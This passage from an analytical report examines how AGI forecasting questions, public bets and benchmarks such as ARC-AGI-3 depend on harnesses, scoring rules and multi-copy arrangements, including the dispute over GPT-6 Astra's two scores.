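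This combination meets the reporting condition because the language model can identify the current step and name the parts in view. Whether it meets the construction condition depends on what else the robot model can do. If the robot model can also fold laundry and wire a plug on the language model's instructions, the combined system applies to many problems. If it can only assemble that one car, the developer has rebuilt C with a better way of describing its work. A committee could draw the line at many points between these two cases, and the demonstration would look the same at all of them.

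Forecasters therefore have to predict the ruling as well as the technology. Suppose a forecaster is certain of every date in the table but thinks there is a 40% chance that judges would accept C. The forecaster should put 40% on 2027 and 60% on 2030. The average falls between 2028 and 2029, when nothing relevant happens.

### Does unity imply generality?

Even a clearly unified system might not be very general. *AI Risk timelines (Colbourn, 2026)* put the chance of AGI in 2026 at 10% and linked to the Metaculus questions. A commenter objected that the indicators in these questions don't add up to general intelligence. The commenter argued that the tests for weakly general AI, apart from the Turing test, are narrow tasks, and that a system that passed them might be good at nothing else.

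Colbourn replied that the clause was there for this reason. He said that four such different tests are informative because one system has to pass them all without special training for only those tasks, and a system that could do that would implicitly be able to do many other things. He pointed to the words about sub-systems "cobbled together".

The commenter answered that the wording doesn't forbid special training. A developer could take an existing language model, such as GPT-5, and train it further on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and Montezuma's Revenge. The model would use one set of weights for every task, with no separable part that only played the game, and it could explain its answers. It would be unified, but the extra training wouldn't make it better at unrelated tasks and might make it worse. Colbourn accepted the point but said nobody seemed to be doing this.

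The commenter is right about the text. "Specialized" describes the sub-systems, not the training, and a single network has no sub-systems in the relevant sense. The phrase "applicable to many problems" gives Colbourn some support, but the clause doesn't say how many problems, or whether they must go beyond the four tests. In the notation above, the clause reverses the order of the minimum and the maximum, so a single system must pass every test, but j still covers only four tests. The clause doesn't establish how well those tests represent other problems.

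Colbourn has a better case on the Turing test, which the commenter agreed was not a narrow task. Judges can ask about anything, so a developer can't prepare for them as it can for one Atari game. In the general AI question, they have two hours and can send pictures and sound, so they would probably recognize a system trained for little beyond the other three tests as a machine. A good conversation is still weak evidence that a system can carry out a long project or learn an unfamiliar job. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak* raises a similar worry, that a model unable to develop new capabilities for itself might still count. That market stood at 76% for "too weak", but very few people had traded on it.

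### A looser rule in a public bet

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027* (December 2024) uses a rule between these extremes. It sets out a bet between Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI systems can perform at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and making Nobel-calibre discoveries.

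Marcus and Brundage say the tasks "should not be performed by 10 completely separate systems", but they don't require one system to do everything. They allow some tailoring to each task, because people also prepare before they write a screenplay, but they don't allow a system built for a single task. As a rough guide to modest tailoring, they suggest a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. For eight tasks, that would be 80 person-weeks, so Brundage could win even after considerable human preparation. Once the work begins, the books, screenplays and scientific discoveries must involve "little or no human involvement", while the programming task may include conversation with a non-expert user.

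One model with a different harness for each task would probably satisfy this rule, because the systems would share their most important part and differ only in their tailoring. Under the Metaculus clause, the same arrangement might lead to an argument about whether ten harnesses make ten systems. Two unrelated models that each mastered four of the tasks would fail the Metaculus clause on a list of those eight tasks. In the bet, their combined total would be eight, and two systems are far fewer than ten. But Marcus could reply that ten was only an illustration and that the purpose was to find evidence of generality.

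Marcus and Brundage give their judges broad discretion to settle such an argument, including the freedom to consult anyone and to rule on how general the successful systems are. Brundage can still win if AI fails at two of the ten tasks. Three of the tasks require work worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize, so AI must complete at least one of those three even if it completes all the others.

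## How much did the harness change one model's score on ARC-AGI-3?

Marcus and Brundage's bet allows limited tailoring for each task. ARC Prize tried to allow none on the official leaderboard of ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that it launched in March 2026. By September, it was publishing two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. The model's weights and the games were the same, but the harnesses differed in what they kept from one turn to the next.

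### How moves become a score

Each game uses a 64-by-64 grid of cells. On every turn, the player sees the grid and takes one action, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. Players have to discover the rules and the goal themselves, and later levels combine what they learned in earlier ones. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered only games that at least two of them had completed. The benchmark has 25 public games for demonstration, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private games for a competition.

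The metric is Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the AI took to complete it, the score for that level is

S = (h / a)².

ARC Prize ranks the people who completed the level by how many actions they took and sets h to the middle person's count, for example the third of five. Suppose that person needed 10 actions. An AI that needs 20 scores (10/20)² = 25%, where a plain ratio would give it 50%. ARC Prize squares the ratio to separate near-human play from clumsy play more sharply. It also stops the AI after five times h, here 50 actions, so the lowest possible score for completing this level is 4%. A level the AI doesn't complete scores zero.

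An AI that beats the baseline can score more than 100% on a level, up to 115% according to the paper's text or about 132% according to its printed formula, which squares 1.15. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the fifth 5/15, so a player who completes only the first three can score at most 6/15, or 40%. The final score is the average over all the games and can't exceed 100%.

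Only moves in the game count as actions. A system can reason for an hour or call a tool many times between two moves without lowering its RHAE, so a harness that uses more computing on each move can make a model look more efficient. Scores in the middle of the range are also hard to interpret. An AI could score 62.7% by completing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline on some games and failing others completely.

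### Why ARC Prize allowed no harness

In March, ARC Prize's policy was to use no harness for its official leaderboard. Some software still had to show the model the grid and carry out its moves, so in practice "no harness" meant a minimal harness that was the same for every model. It offered no tools, and its short prompt included the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." The best score at launch was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

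ARC Prize wanted to measure the AI's general intelligence without the human intelligence that goes into a harness built for these games. An engineer who has studied the games can write much of the solution into the software. To show this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a separate list open to any harness, also includes ARC Prize's own "Human Intelligence Harness", which scored 95.3% on the public games. The OpenClaw harness, which ARC Prize adapted to the same games and allowed to use memory and code execution, scored 5.2%. Memory and tools evidently helped much less than knowledge of the games, at least with the models of last spring.

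ARC Prize also had evidence that a harness helped on some games and not others. It hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from a team at Duke University. On the game BP35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that success on games the builders had seen doesn't carry over to games they hadn't.

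This example is weak support for that conclusion. Neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three games the paper lists as the ones the builders worked from, although The Decoder, a technology news site, described the 97.1% as a result on a known game and the 0% as a result on an unfamiliar one. If the list is right, the harness transferred very well to one new game and not at all to another. The Duke harness let the model run Python code to retrieve and reorganise information from its past actions, which is useful in many games. BP35 may require something other than a better memory. ARC Prize's worry about human knowledge in the harness doesn't depend on this test, and the replay harness is better evidence for it.

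A rule about harnesses also can't stop a developer from preparing a model through training. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the official leaderboard in July, nearly four times the previous record. *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, in The Decoder, pointed out that Anthropic had developed the model after the benchmark's format became public. Anthropic could have trained it on similar puzzles, although there is no direct evidence that it did. On Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less.

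### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had held that previous record, with 7.8%. OpenAI thought this was strangely low for a model that had completed the video game Pokémon FireRed and helped with open problems in mathematics. Its staff read some of Sol's attempts and traced much of the trouble to the official harness, as OpenAI explains in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

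OpenAI's models write private reasoning before their visible replies. The official harness kept the replies in context but discarded the reasoning after every action, so Sol had access to its earlier moves and some brief notes without the plans and deductions behind them. The harness also discarded the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, so in a long game Sol eventually lost the record of its early moves.

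Suppose that on turn 30 the model deduces that a door opens only after the player has pressed a switch twice. It presses the switch once, and its reply contains only the name of that action. On turn 31, it can see that it pressed the switch but not why, so it has to make the deduction again. If it had written the rule in its reply, the harness would have kept the rule until the history grew too long. Results on the official test therefore depended partly on whether a model wrote its conclusions in its replies.

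OpenAI reran the public games with two settings of its Responses API, an interface that customers' software uses to call its models. "Retained reasoning" keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. "Compaction" replaces a long history with a summary instead of cutting off the oldest part. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI reports the score only for the two settings together, so how much each contributed is unknown. For comparison, OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on these games. This is well below 100%, probably because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed to complete a level.

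OpenAI argued that it trains its models with their earlier reasoning available and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. In its view, the official harness removed a feature that the models had learned to rely on and that most users would never switch off.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted much of this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he still ruled out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contain knowledge of its format, but would allow general settings that nobody had developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every API customer could use. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if companies use different settings, and considered it acceptable as long as testers report the settings and the cost. The Decoder interpreted his answer as a concession that the official test had put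 Sol at a disadvantage. It also described an unresolved dispute over whether ARC Prize had called Sol through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If it had, the official comparison between Sol and Opus 5 was less equal than a common harness would suggest.

The Decoder's headline claim that Sol's 38.3% beats Opus 5's 30.2% also compares scores on different sets of games. Sol's score is for the public games, while official scores such as Opus 5's are for the semi-private ones. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private games, which suggests that the public games were easier for it. The ARC-AGI-3 paper also calls them easier, but ARC Prize calls them harder in its current testing policy. There is no reliable way to convert a score on one set into a score on the other.

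### GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and carries forward only what the model writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these are the two settings OpenAI had recommended in July. ARC Prize ran each harness at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much private reasoning the model does.

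| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

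At maximum effort, Astra scored 35.9 points higher in the Provider Adapter than in the Standard harness, at about a third less cost. It scored higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter (96.7%) than with maximum effort in the Standard harness (62.7%). The effort setting changed the score by only 3.2 points in the Provider Adapter, compared with 45.2 points in the Standard harness. More reasoning seems to have helped mainly when Astra had to keep reconstructing information it had already obtained.

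ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run for each result, so the differences of a point or two within the Provider Adapter column may be chance. The 99.9% is the best of six results, because OpenAI reports the highest score at any effort level. Neither of these explains the gap between the harnesses, which is at least 35 points at every setting.

Oddly, Astra scored twice as high in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. At low effort, the model would do some of that thinking in private, and the harness would discard it. Alternatively, the low-effort run may have been unlucky.

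Astra made good use of its notes in the Standard harness. It invented a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules it had discovered and the moves it planned. One note contained the turn number, the player's coordinates, whether the player was carrying anything and which way it was facing. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense. A model that writes such notes loses less when the harness discards its reasoning, so the harness's effect on the score depends partly on how well the model takes notes.

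The Standard harness slowed Astra down even on games it could solve in both harnesses. ARC Prize compared the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both, this time including the public games. The Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) and were about 3.66 times faster.

### Comparing Astra with earlier models

The results table in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Astra's 99.9% in the same row as 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. A footnote explains that Astra ran in OpenAI's harness, which "changes two settings" and doesn't specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but it doesn't mention that the other two scores came from the official harness. The announcement also quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying that Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels, "effectively reaching human parity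 on the benchmark". The 96% comes from the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, where Astra used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the baseline.

Many news reports repeated the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8%. The technology site TNW did too, but later corrected itself in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which concluded that the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, since both scores come from the Standard harness. Some coverage got this right from the start, including *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026). Astra's score is about eight times Sol's on the Standard harness, rather than the nearly thirteen times implied by comparing 99.9% with 7.8%.

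There is no single correct way to divide the 92.1 points between 7.8% and 99.9% into a part due to the model and a part due to the harness, because the value of each change depends on whether the other has already happened. Changing the model first and the harness second gives 54.9 points for the model and 37.2 for the harness. Changing the harness first could give a different answer. For example, if Sol scored 35% on the semi-private games in the Provider Adapter, the harness would account for 27.2 points and the model for 64.9.

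TNW's headline therefore goes too far in the other direction. The 99.9% required the harness, but it also required a much better model, since Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games with OpenAI's settings.

TNW also argues that an assembled system scored the 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. That is true of the weights, but any developer can use the same API features, as TNW notes. A customer who follows OpenAI's recommendations gets something close to the system that ARC Prize tested, while one who builds their own minimal interface may get something closer to the 62.7% system, under the same product name and at the same price per token.

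### Is memory part of the model?

Sun and colleagues' definition puts retained reasoning and compaction outside the model. ARC Prize's original policy instead counted whatever a company ran on its side of the API as part of what was being tested. ARC Prize promised to report systems "served behind a general-purpose API" that nobody had specially prepared for the benchmark. It accepted that a model might use its own tools behind the API, where ARC Prize couldn't see them.

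Retained reasoning and compaction are features of OpenAI's API, so under that wording they were arguably part of the tested system from the start. The paper also predicted that the best general ideas from harness research would move behind the API, as chain-of-thought prompting had. If the API is the boundary, code that an outside developer writes to save a model's notes is a harness, but the same function offered as a setting by the model's provider is part of "the model".

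Chollet's rule avoids this difficulty because it depends on what the software was made for and who can use it, not on where it runs. By his rule, OpenAI's settings are general help because they contain no information about the games, OpenAI already used them in its products, and all API customers can use them. The human replay harness is plainly task-specific help. The Duke harness is harder to classify because its builders aimed it at ARC-AGI-3, but its central idea, searching the history with code, would help with many other tasks.

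OpenAI's memory features are best described as a general harness that the developer supplies and the model has learned to use. They are neither part of the model's weights nor a hidden solution to the games. This doesn't settle which harness a benchmark should use, and both sides of that dispute have a good case.

A common minimal interface lets people compare models from different companies without also comparing the companies' memory software. Everything that passes from one turn to the next is visible text, so outsiders can read what the model had learned about the game, whereas the Provider Adapter preserves reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see. ARC Prize's view that a future AGI should need no more than the Standard harness is also reasonable, since an intelligent person with a poor memory could do fairly well with a notebook.

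But an identical interface can still affect models unequally. In the Standard harness, a model trained to put its thinking in the visible reply loses little of that thinking after each turn, while one trained to think privately may lose most of it. This also complicates the comparison with people. ARC Prize's testing policy aims to give humans and AI systems the same procedure, but the human participants could remember why they had made their last move. In this respect, the Provider Adapter is closer to the human test.

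Testing with the provider's own settings also shows what customers can expect from the product, but only until those settings change. When OpenAI announced Astra, it introduced a new memory system for Codex that keeps notes and lets the model search earlier parts of its work instead of relying on repeated summaries (compaction). OpenAI planned to make this system the default for Astra within weeks. A score that used compaction would then describe the product as it was at launch.

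Neither harness lets the model run code. ARC Prize also tried Astra in one that does, called PRO-LONG. Astra wrote its own software for each game there, including a program that planned routes through a maze with moving guards. This raises the further question of who deserves credit for a harness that the model wrote.

### Two scores for each model

ARC Prize decided in September to report labelled results from both harnesses. It says the Standard harness tests how models compare under the same interface, and the Provider Adapter tests how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. A company could still publicise only the higher score, but readers can look up the other.

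ARC Prize did not claim that either score showed Astra to be AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a perfect result would not prove AGI, and in September it repeated that the games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format, unlike most real-world problems. TNW quotes Mike Knoop, ARC Prize's other co-founder, as writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

Other models have since reached similar scores. By November 20, 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Many recent models scored far lower, including xAI's Grok 4.7 at 10.05%.

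This summary table lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per entry without naming the harness. GPT-6's 99.95% must come from the Provider Adapter, since its best score in the Standard harness was 62.7%. The same column includes GPT-5.6's 7.78%, which does come from the Standard harness. The table also has a single GPT-6 entry for Astra, Sol and Luna. Anyone who used the column to measure progress since July would repeat the comparison that TNW had to correct. The column also can't settle a forecast about a model's score "in the Standard harness", even though GPT-6.2's 100.00% looks as if it should.

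## Do harnesses matter as much elsewhere, and does it count if the AI writes its own?

Changing the harness can move a model's score on a coding benchmark by as much as 15%, but some careful comparisons have found no detectable difference. The gap of 35 points or more between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores is therefore not typical. ARC Prize objects that people put their own intelligence into a harness, and that objection applies even when the effect is small. It is harder to apply when the model writes the harness itself. Current models can do this, but with very uneven results.

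### Harness effects on coding tasks

SWE-bench Verified asks a model to repair faults in real Python projects, and automated tests check the repairs. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, reports that switching harnesses changes scores on this benchmark by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Most switches presumably matter less, since these figures are maximums. Epoch AI considers the harness the most important choice in setting up such a test, especially for weaker models. On GPQA Diamond, where the model is given little more than a prompt, Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness setting for the open model gpt-oss. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be chance on a test of 198 questions.

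Epoch AI recommends a standard harness for comparing models, and leading commercial harnesses for finding out how much current AI can do. SWE-bench's developers publish a "bash-only" ranking, in which every model works through the same command line. GPT-5 Mini scores 59.9% there, but a ranking that uses only one harness can't show how much that score would change with another. Epoch AI's own harness is almost as simple. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores improved significantly after an upgrade in February 2026, but the test environments and token limits also changed at that time, so the harness's share of the gain is unknown.

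METR, a research organisation that tests AI capabilities, found no clear advantage for commercial harnesses. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would take. Its two usual harnesses are ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results, and Triframe, in which several copies of the model propose and rate each action. Some readers suspected that models looked weaker in these harnesses than in products that companies have spent years improving. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this by running Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe.

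When METR repeatedly resampled its results to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, although the tests could have missed a moderate difference. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon. METR points out that people mostly use these products interactively, while its tests have no user. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a task by offering further help, even though there was no user to reply.

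A harness can also affect the cost of solving a task much more than the success rate. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compares three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, using the models Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5. For each model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses, and only the largest difference was distinguishable from zero. The number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Whether an AI reaches a milestone that requires it to be cheaper than a human worker could therefore depend on the harness, even if its success rate does not.

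Differences of a few points can also come from computing resources. Anthropic's *Infrastructure noise* found a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the set-ups with the most and least resources. Researchers who don't control for these resources could easily mistake their effect for a harness effect.

### Why some effects are large

Harness effects seem largest when one harness lacks something that the task requires. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, suggest that the harness makes little difference on Terminal-Bench because a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most tasks that models can solve at all. METR's comparison fits this explanation, since all four harnesses let the model act, see the result and continue. On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, the Standard harness discarded reasoning that the model needed for its next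 move.

The size of the effect also depends on the model. Wang and colleagues tested two models on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, each in a commercial coding harness and in VISTA, a harness researchers had built for these games, with VISTA's memory features switched off. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 44.3 in Claude Code and 43.3 in VISTA. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 4.6 in Codex and 21.1 in VISTA. Using VISTA barely changed the stronger model's score but raised the weaker one's considerably, although the two models used different commercial harnesses.

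A harness's average effect can hide changes in how models rank. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. For some benchmarks, the team used both a specialised harness and a general one. Comparisons had been difficult because earlier researchers had tested four or more of these models in the same harness on only two of the nine benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues excluded one harness for an airline customer-service test after discovering that leaked data had invalidated its results.

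Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed a larger set of runs from this leaderboard together with 13 benchmarks from another collection. They estimated reliability, the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between competitors. Reliability was 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking fixed pairs of model and harness, but only 0.148 to 0.841, depending on the benchmark, for ranking models regardless of harness.

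More tasks can't fully solve this problem. With an unlimited number of tasks, the formula for the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark becomes

R = V(model) / [V(model) + V(fit) / h],

where V(model) is the variance between models, V(fit) is the variance that arises because some models suit some harnesses better, and h is the number of harnesses. If the two variances are equal, a benchmark with one harness can't exceed R = 0.5, while one with four harnesses can reach 0.8. In the actual data, Hardy and colleagues calculate that endless extra tasks would improve reliability by at most 0.097. Their estimates for individual benchmarks are imprecise, because the leaderboard has only two or three harnesses for each. But the results support treating a leaderboard position as evidence about a pair, and only weakly about the model in it.

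### Can a model build its own harness?

The objection about human help would be much weaker if the model did the engineering itself. Lehmann and Vahdati tested whether it could.

The experiment had nine conditions: seven models at high reasoning effort, and two of them again at extra-high effort. In each condition, the model built an ARC-AGI-3 harness from scratch three separate times and revised each one twice, producing 27 independent lineages of three versions each. The model worked in OpenCode, a general coding harness similar to Claude Code. It received documentation for the game interface, software for calling itself during play, and a prompt to aim for high scores at a sensible cost. The prompt contained no game rules and no advice on harness design.

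A new harness first had to run on two games without crashing. If it failed, the model received the error report and could attempt up to ten repairs. The working harness then played five development games, and the model received its own code along with the record of play, the scores and the costs. It could change any part of the code or leave it alone. After the second revision, Lehmann and Vahdati evaluated all 81 versions on twenty held-out public games, from which the models received no feedback.

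| Model and effort | First version, held-out score | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 82.9 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 42.0 | 41.9 |
| Claude Opus 5, extra high | 31.3 | 39.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 26.2 | 28.6 |
| Claude Fable 5, high | 21.1 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 11.7 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, high | 4.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 0.1 | 0.4 |

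Each figure averages three lineages. Individual harnesses varied more, and the first versions alone ranged from 0 to 97.14. Every model produced a harness that ran, but only Astra consistently produced one that solved most of the games.

Each score combines a model's ability to build a harness with its ability to play through it, because the same model did both. Lehmann and Vahdati separated the two by swapping some of the players. Terra and Luna scored only 1 to 6 points more in Sol's harnesses than in their own, so poor play was holding them back. Sol scored about 25 points less in Sonnet's harnesses than in its own, which suggests that Sonnet built poor ones. Sonnet might also be a poor player, but nobody tested it in a harness built by Sol.

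People have helped to build much better harnesses for some of these models. In Tycho, a harness that Lehmann and Vahdati developed with a colleague, Opus 5 at extra-high effort scores 100 on all the public games, compared with 39.9 in its own revised harnesses. The model can therefore play far better than its own harnesses allowed, but the gap doesn't isolate the effect of human help, because Tycho's developers compared four strategies on the full public set before choosing one. Tycho also called Opus 5 about 600 times per game, while the harnesses that Opus 5 wrote called it about 18 times.

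### Building, improving and choosing

Models were much less reliable at improving a harness than at building one. After two revisions, the average score rose by 8.42 points on the development games but only 2.80 points on the held-out games. The 95% interval for the held-out gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the true average effect could be zero or a useful improvement. There is stronger evidence that gains on the development games overstated the benefit, since the two gains differed by 5.62 points, with an interval from 1.78 to 9.77.

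The held-out score rose in 15 lineages and fell in 12, but some of these changes were probably noise, since ten runs of one unchanged harness scored from 43.4 to 55.4. With 27 lineages, the experiment could reliably detect only an average change of at least about 6.5 points. Lehmann and Vahdati repeated the tests for one lineage with a large gain and one with a large loss. The repeat tests showed a gain of about 31 points for the first and a loss of about 17 for the second, so at least some revisions really did help or harm.

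Sol's changes to its harness raised the score in one lineage and lowered it in another. In the first, Sol found that the harness had hit its own limit of 100 decisions in three development games. It raised the limit and improved the harness's observations and memory, and the held-out score rose from 29.2 to 53.6 at almost the same cost. In the second, Sol replaced a continuous history with separate calls and a short notebook. The prompt had asked Sol to economise, and the cost per game fell from $31 to $7, but the score also fell, from 44.0 to 22.0. OpenAI had blamed a similar loss of memory for Sol's poor official score, but the cause is uncertain here because several parts changed at once.

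The models could leave the harness unchanged, but each of the 54 revisions added or removed at least 84 lines of code. Keeping whichever of the three versions scored highest on the development games would have raised the average held-out gain from 2.80 to 4.53 points and reduced the number of lineages that got worse from 12 to 5. Choosing with perfect knowledge of the held-out scores would have raised the average gain to 6.13. However, Lehmann and Vahdati proposed selecting by development score only after seeing the held-out results, and nobody has tested it on new lineages.

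The rule works because it compares a revision's score with the old version's, regardless of how plausible the revision looks. Lehmann and Vahdati cite another experiment, SEAGym, in which 39 of 40 scheduled updates to a harness were completed while success on the test tasks fell by 14.5 points, which suggests that completing an update is poor evidence that it was worth making.

### Is an evolved harness better than another attempt?

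In July 2026, Wang and colleagues compared automatic harness revision with a simpler use of the same resources. They gave each method five rounds, since a revised harness can look better merely because the system has had more attempts at the tasks. They used the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

When each task's own tests could identify a successful attempt, five independent attempts in the original harness solved 82.0% of the tasks on average, and five attempts spread over successive versions of the harness solved 79.0%. A single attempt solved 69.7% in the evolved harness and 67.6% in the original. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from having several chances and a reliable way to recognise success.

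The small gain also didn't carry over to new tasks. Wang and colleagues let the models revise the harness using 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose a version, and tested that version on the remaining 34. The average success rate on those 34 was 63.2% both before and after the revisions.

On ARC-AGI-3, the same study found large gains. The models started from VISTA without its memory features and could add memory, instructions and tools while playing a game. With the same limit on actions, Opus 4.8 rose from 43.3 to 77.5 and Terra from 21.1 to 38.2. Terra wrote tools to compare screens and keep track of routes, and its score on one game rose from 11.8 to 100. On another set of long games, from EdgeBench, the average gains were smaller: 6.4 points for Opus 4.8 and 3.9 for GPT-5.4.

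These results are compatible with Lehmann and Vahdati's because Wang and colleagues let the harness adapt to the game in progress, while Lehmann and Vahdati required it to work on games the builder had never seen. The games also gave frequent feedback, and Wang and colleagues counted the best score reached during the run, so a bad late revision couldn't lower the result. Models seem to be better at fitting a harness to a specific problem than at making general improvements, although the two studies used different models and starting harnesses.

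### What people still supplied

If a model writes the harness, people don't supply the solution in the way they do with ARC Prize's replay harness. So the 94.4 Astra scored with its own harnesses is better evidence of what it can do than the same score from a harness full of human knowledge about the games. But the score is still not for Astra alone, and it doesn't show that Astra could have improved the harness without help in setting up the process.

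People built OpenCode, wrote the prompt and documentation, and chose the practice games. They also decided that there would be two revisions, that a crash would produce an error report, and that the model would see its scores after each round. The scores are especially important because they measured success objectively, and a model working on an open scientific problem might receive nothing comparable. The experiment was autonomous in the sense that nobody edited the code or gave advice between stages, and a claim based on it should specify that these two kinds of help were absent.

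It also matters which model did the work and when. Astra's maze-planning program was part of its performance because Astra wrote it during the test. Preparing a harness after practising on five similar games is closer to studying for an exam, so a description of the result should mention the practice. When Terra plays in a harness that Sol built, the achievement belongs to a system of two models, even though only Terra runs during the game.

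Someone must also choose which version to submit, and a person who does so is a human in the loop. Software could apply Lehmann and Vahdati's rule automatically, but in their experiment people came up with it after the models had failed to choose a version themselves.

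## When do many copies working together count as one achiever?

Many copies count as one achiever when a single arrangement takes in the whole task, does all the dividing, checking and choosing, and returns one result. It doesn't matter whether the copies share weights or a company sells them under one name. The reasons lie in how copies produce a result together, which they can do by making independent attempts from which someone or something selects one, by voting, or by dividing the work.

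### Independent attempts need a selector

Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts. If ten copies try independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the chance that at least one is right is about 89%. But someone who picks one of the ten answers at random is still right only 20% of the time. The gain from 20% to 89% comes entirely from recognising the right answer, so the credit for it belongs to whoever or whatever selects the answer.

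Selecting a successful attempt is sometimes easy. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, each command-line task came with tests that could identify one. Someone with a new task and no tests would have to find another way to choose.

With an imperfect checker, extra copies help less. Suppose the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If 20 of 100 attempts are right, it accepts 18 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so 69% of the accepted answers are right. If ten copies try and the system submits the first accepted answer, it submits something about 95% of the time and is right about 66% of the time. With more copies, the system would almost always submit something, but its accuracy could never exceed 69%. A checker that accepted only 1% of wrong answers would raise that limit to 96%.

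The same checker is much less useful on a harder problem. If only 1% of attempts succeed, 1,000 attempts produce 10 right answers and 990 wrong ones. The checker accepts 9 of the right answers and 99 of the wrong ones, so about 8% of the answers it accepts are right. For difficult research problems, the best available checker may be a human expert. An expert who chooses which answer to submit is part of the achiever, but one who only marks the submitted answer is not.

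### Voting and shared errors

Voting doesn't need a separate checker, because the copies' agreement determines the answer. If five copies each have a 70% chance of being right on a two-way choice and their errors are independent, the probability that at least three are right is

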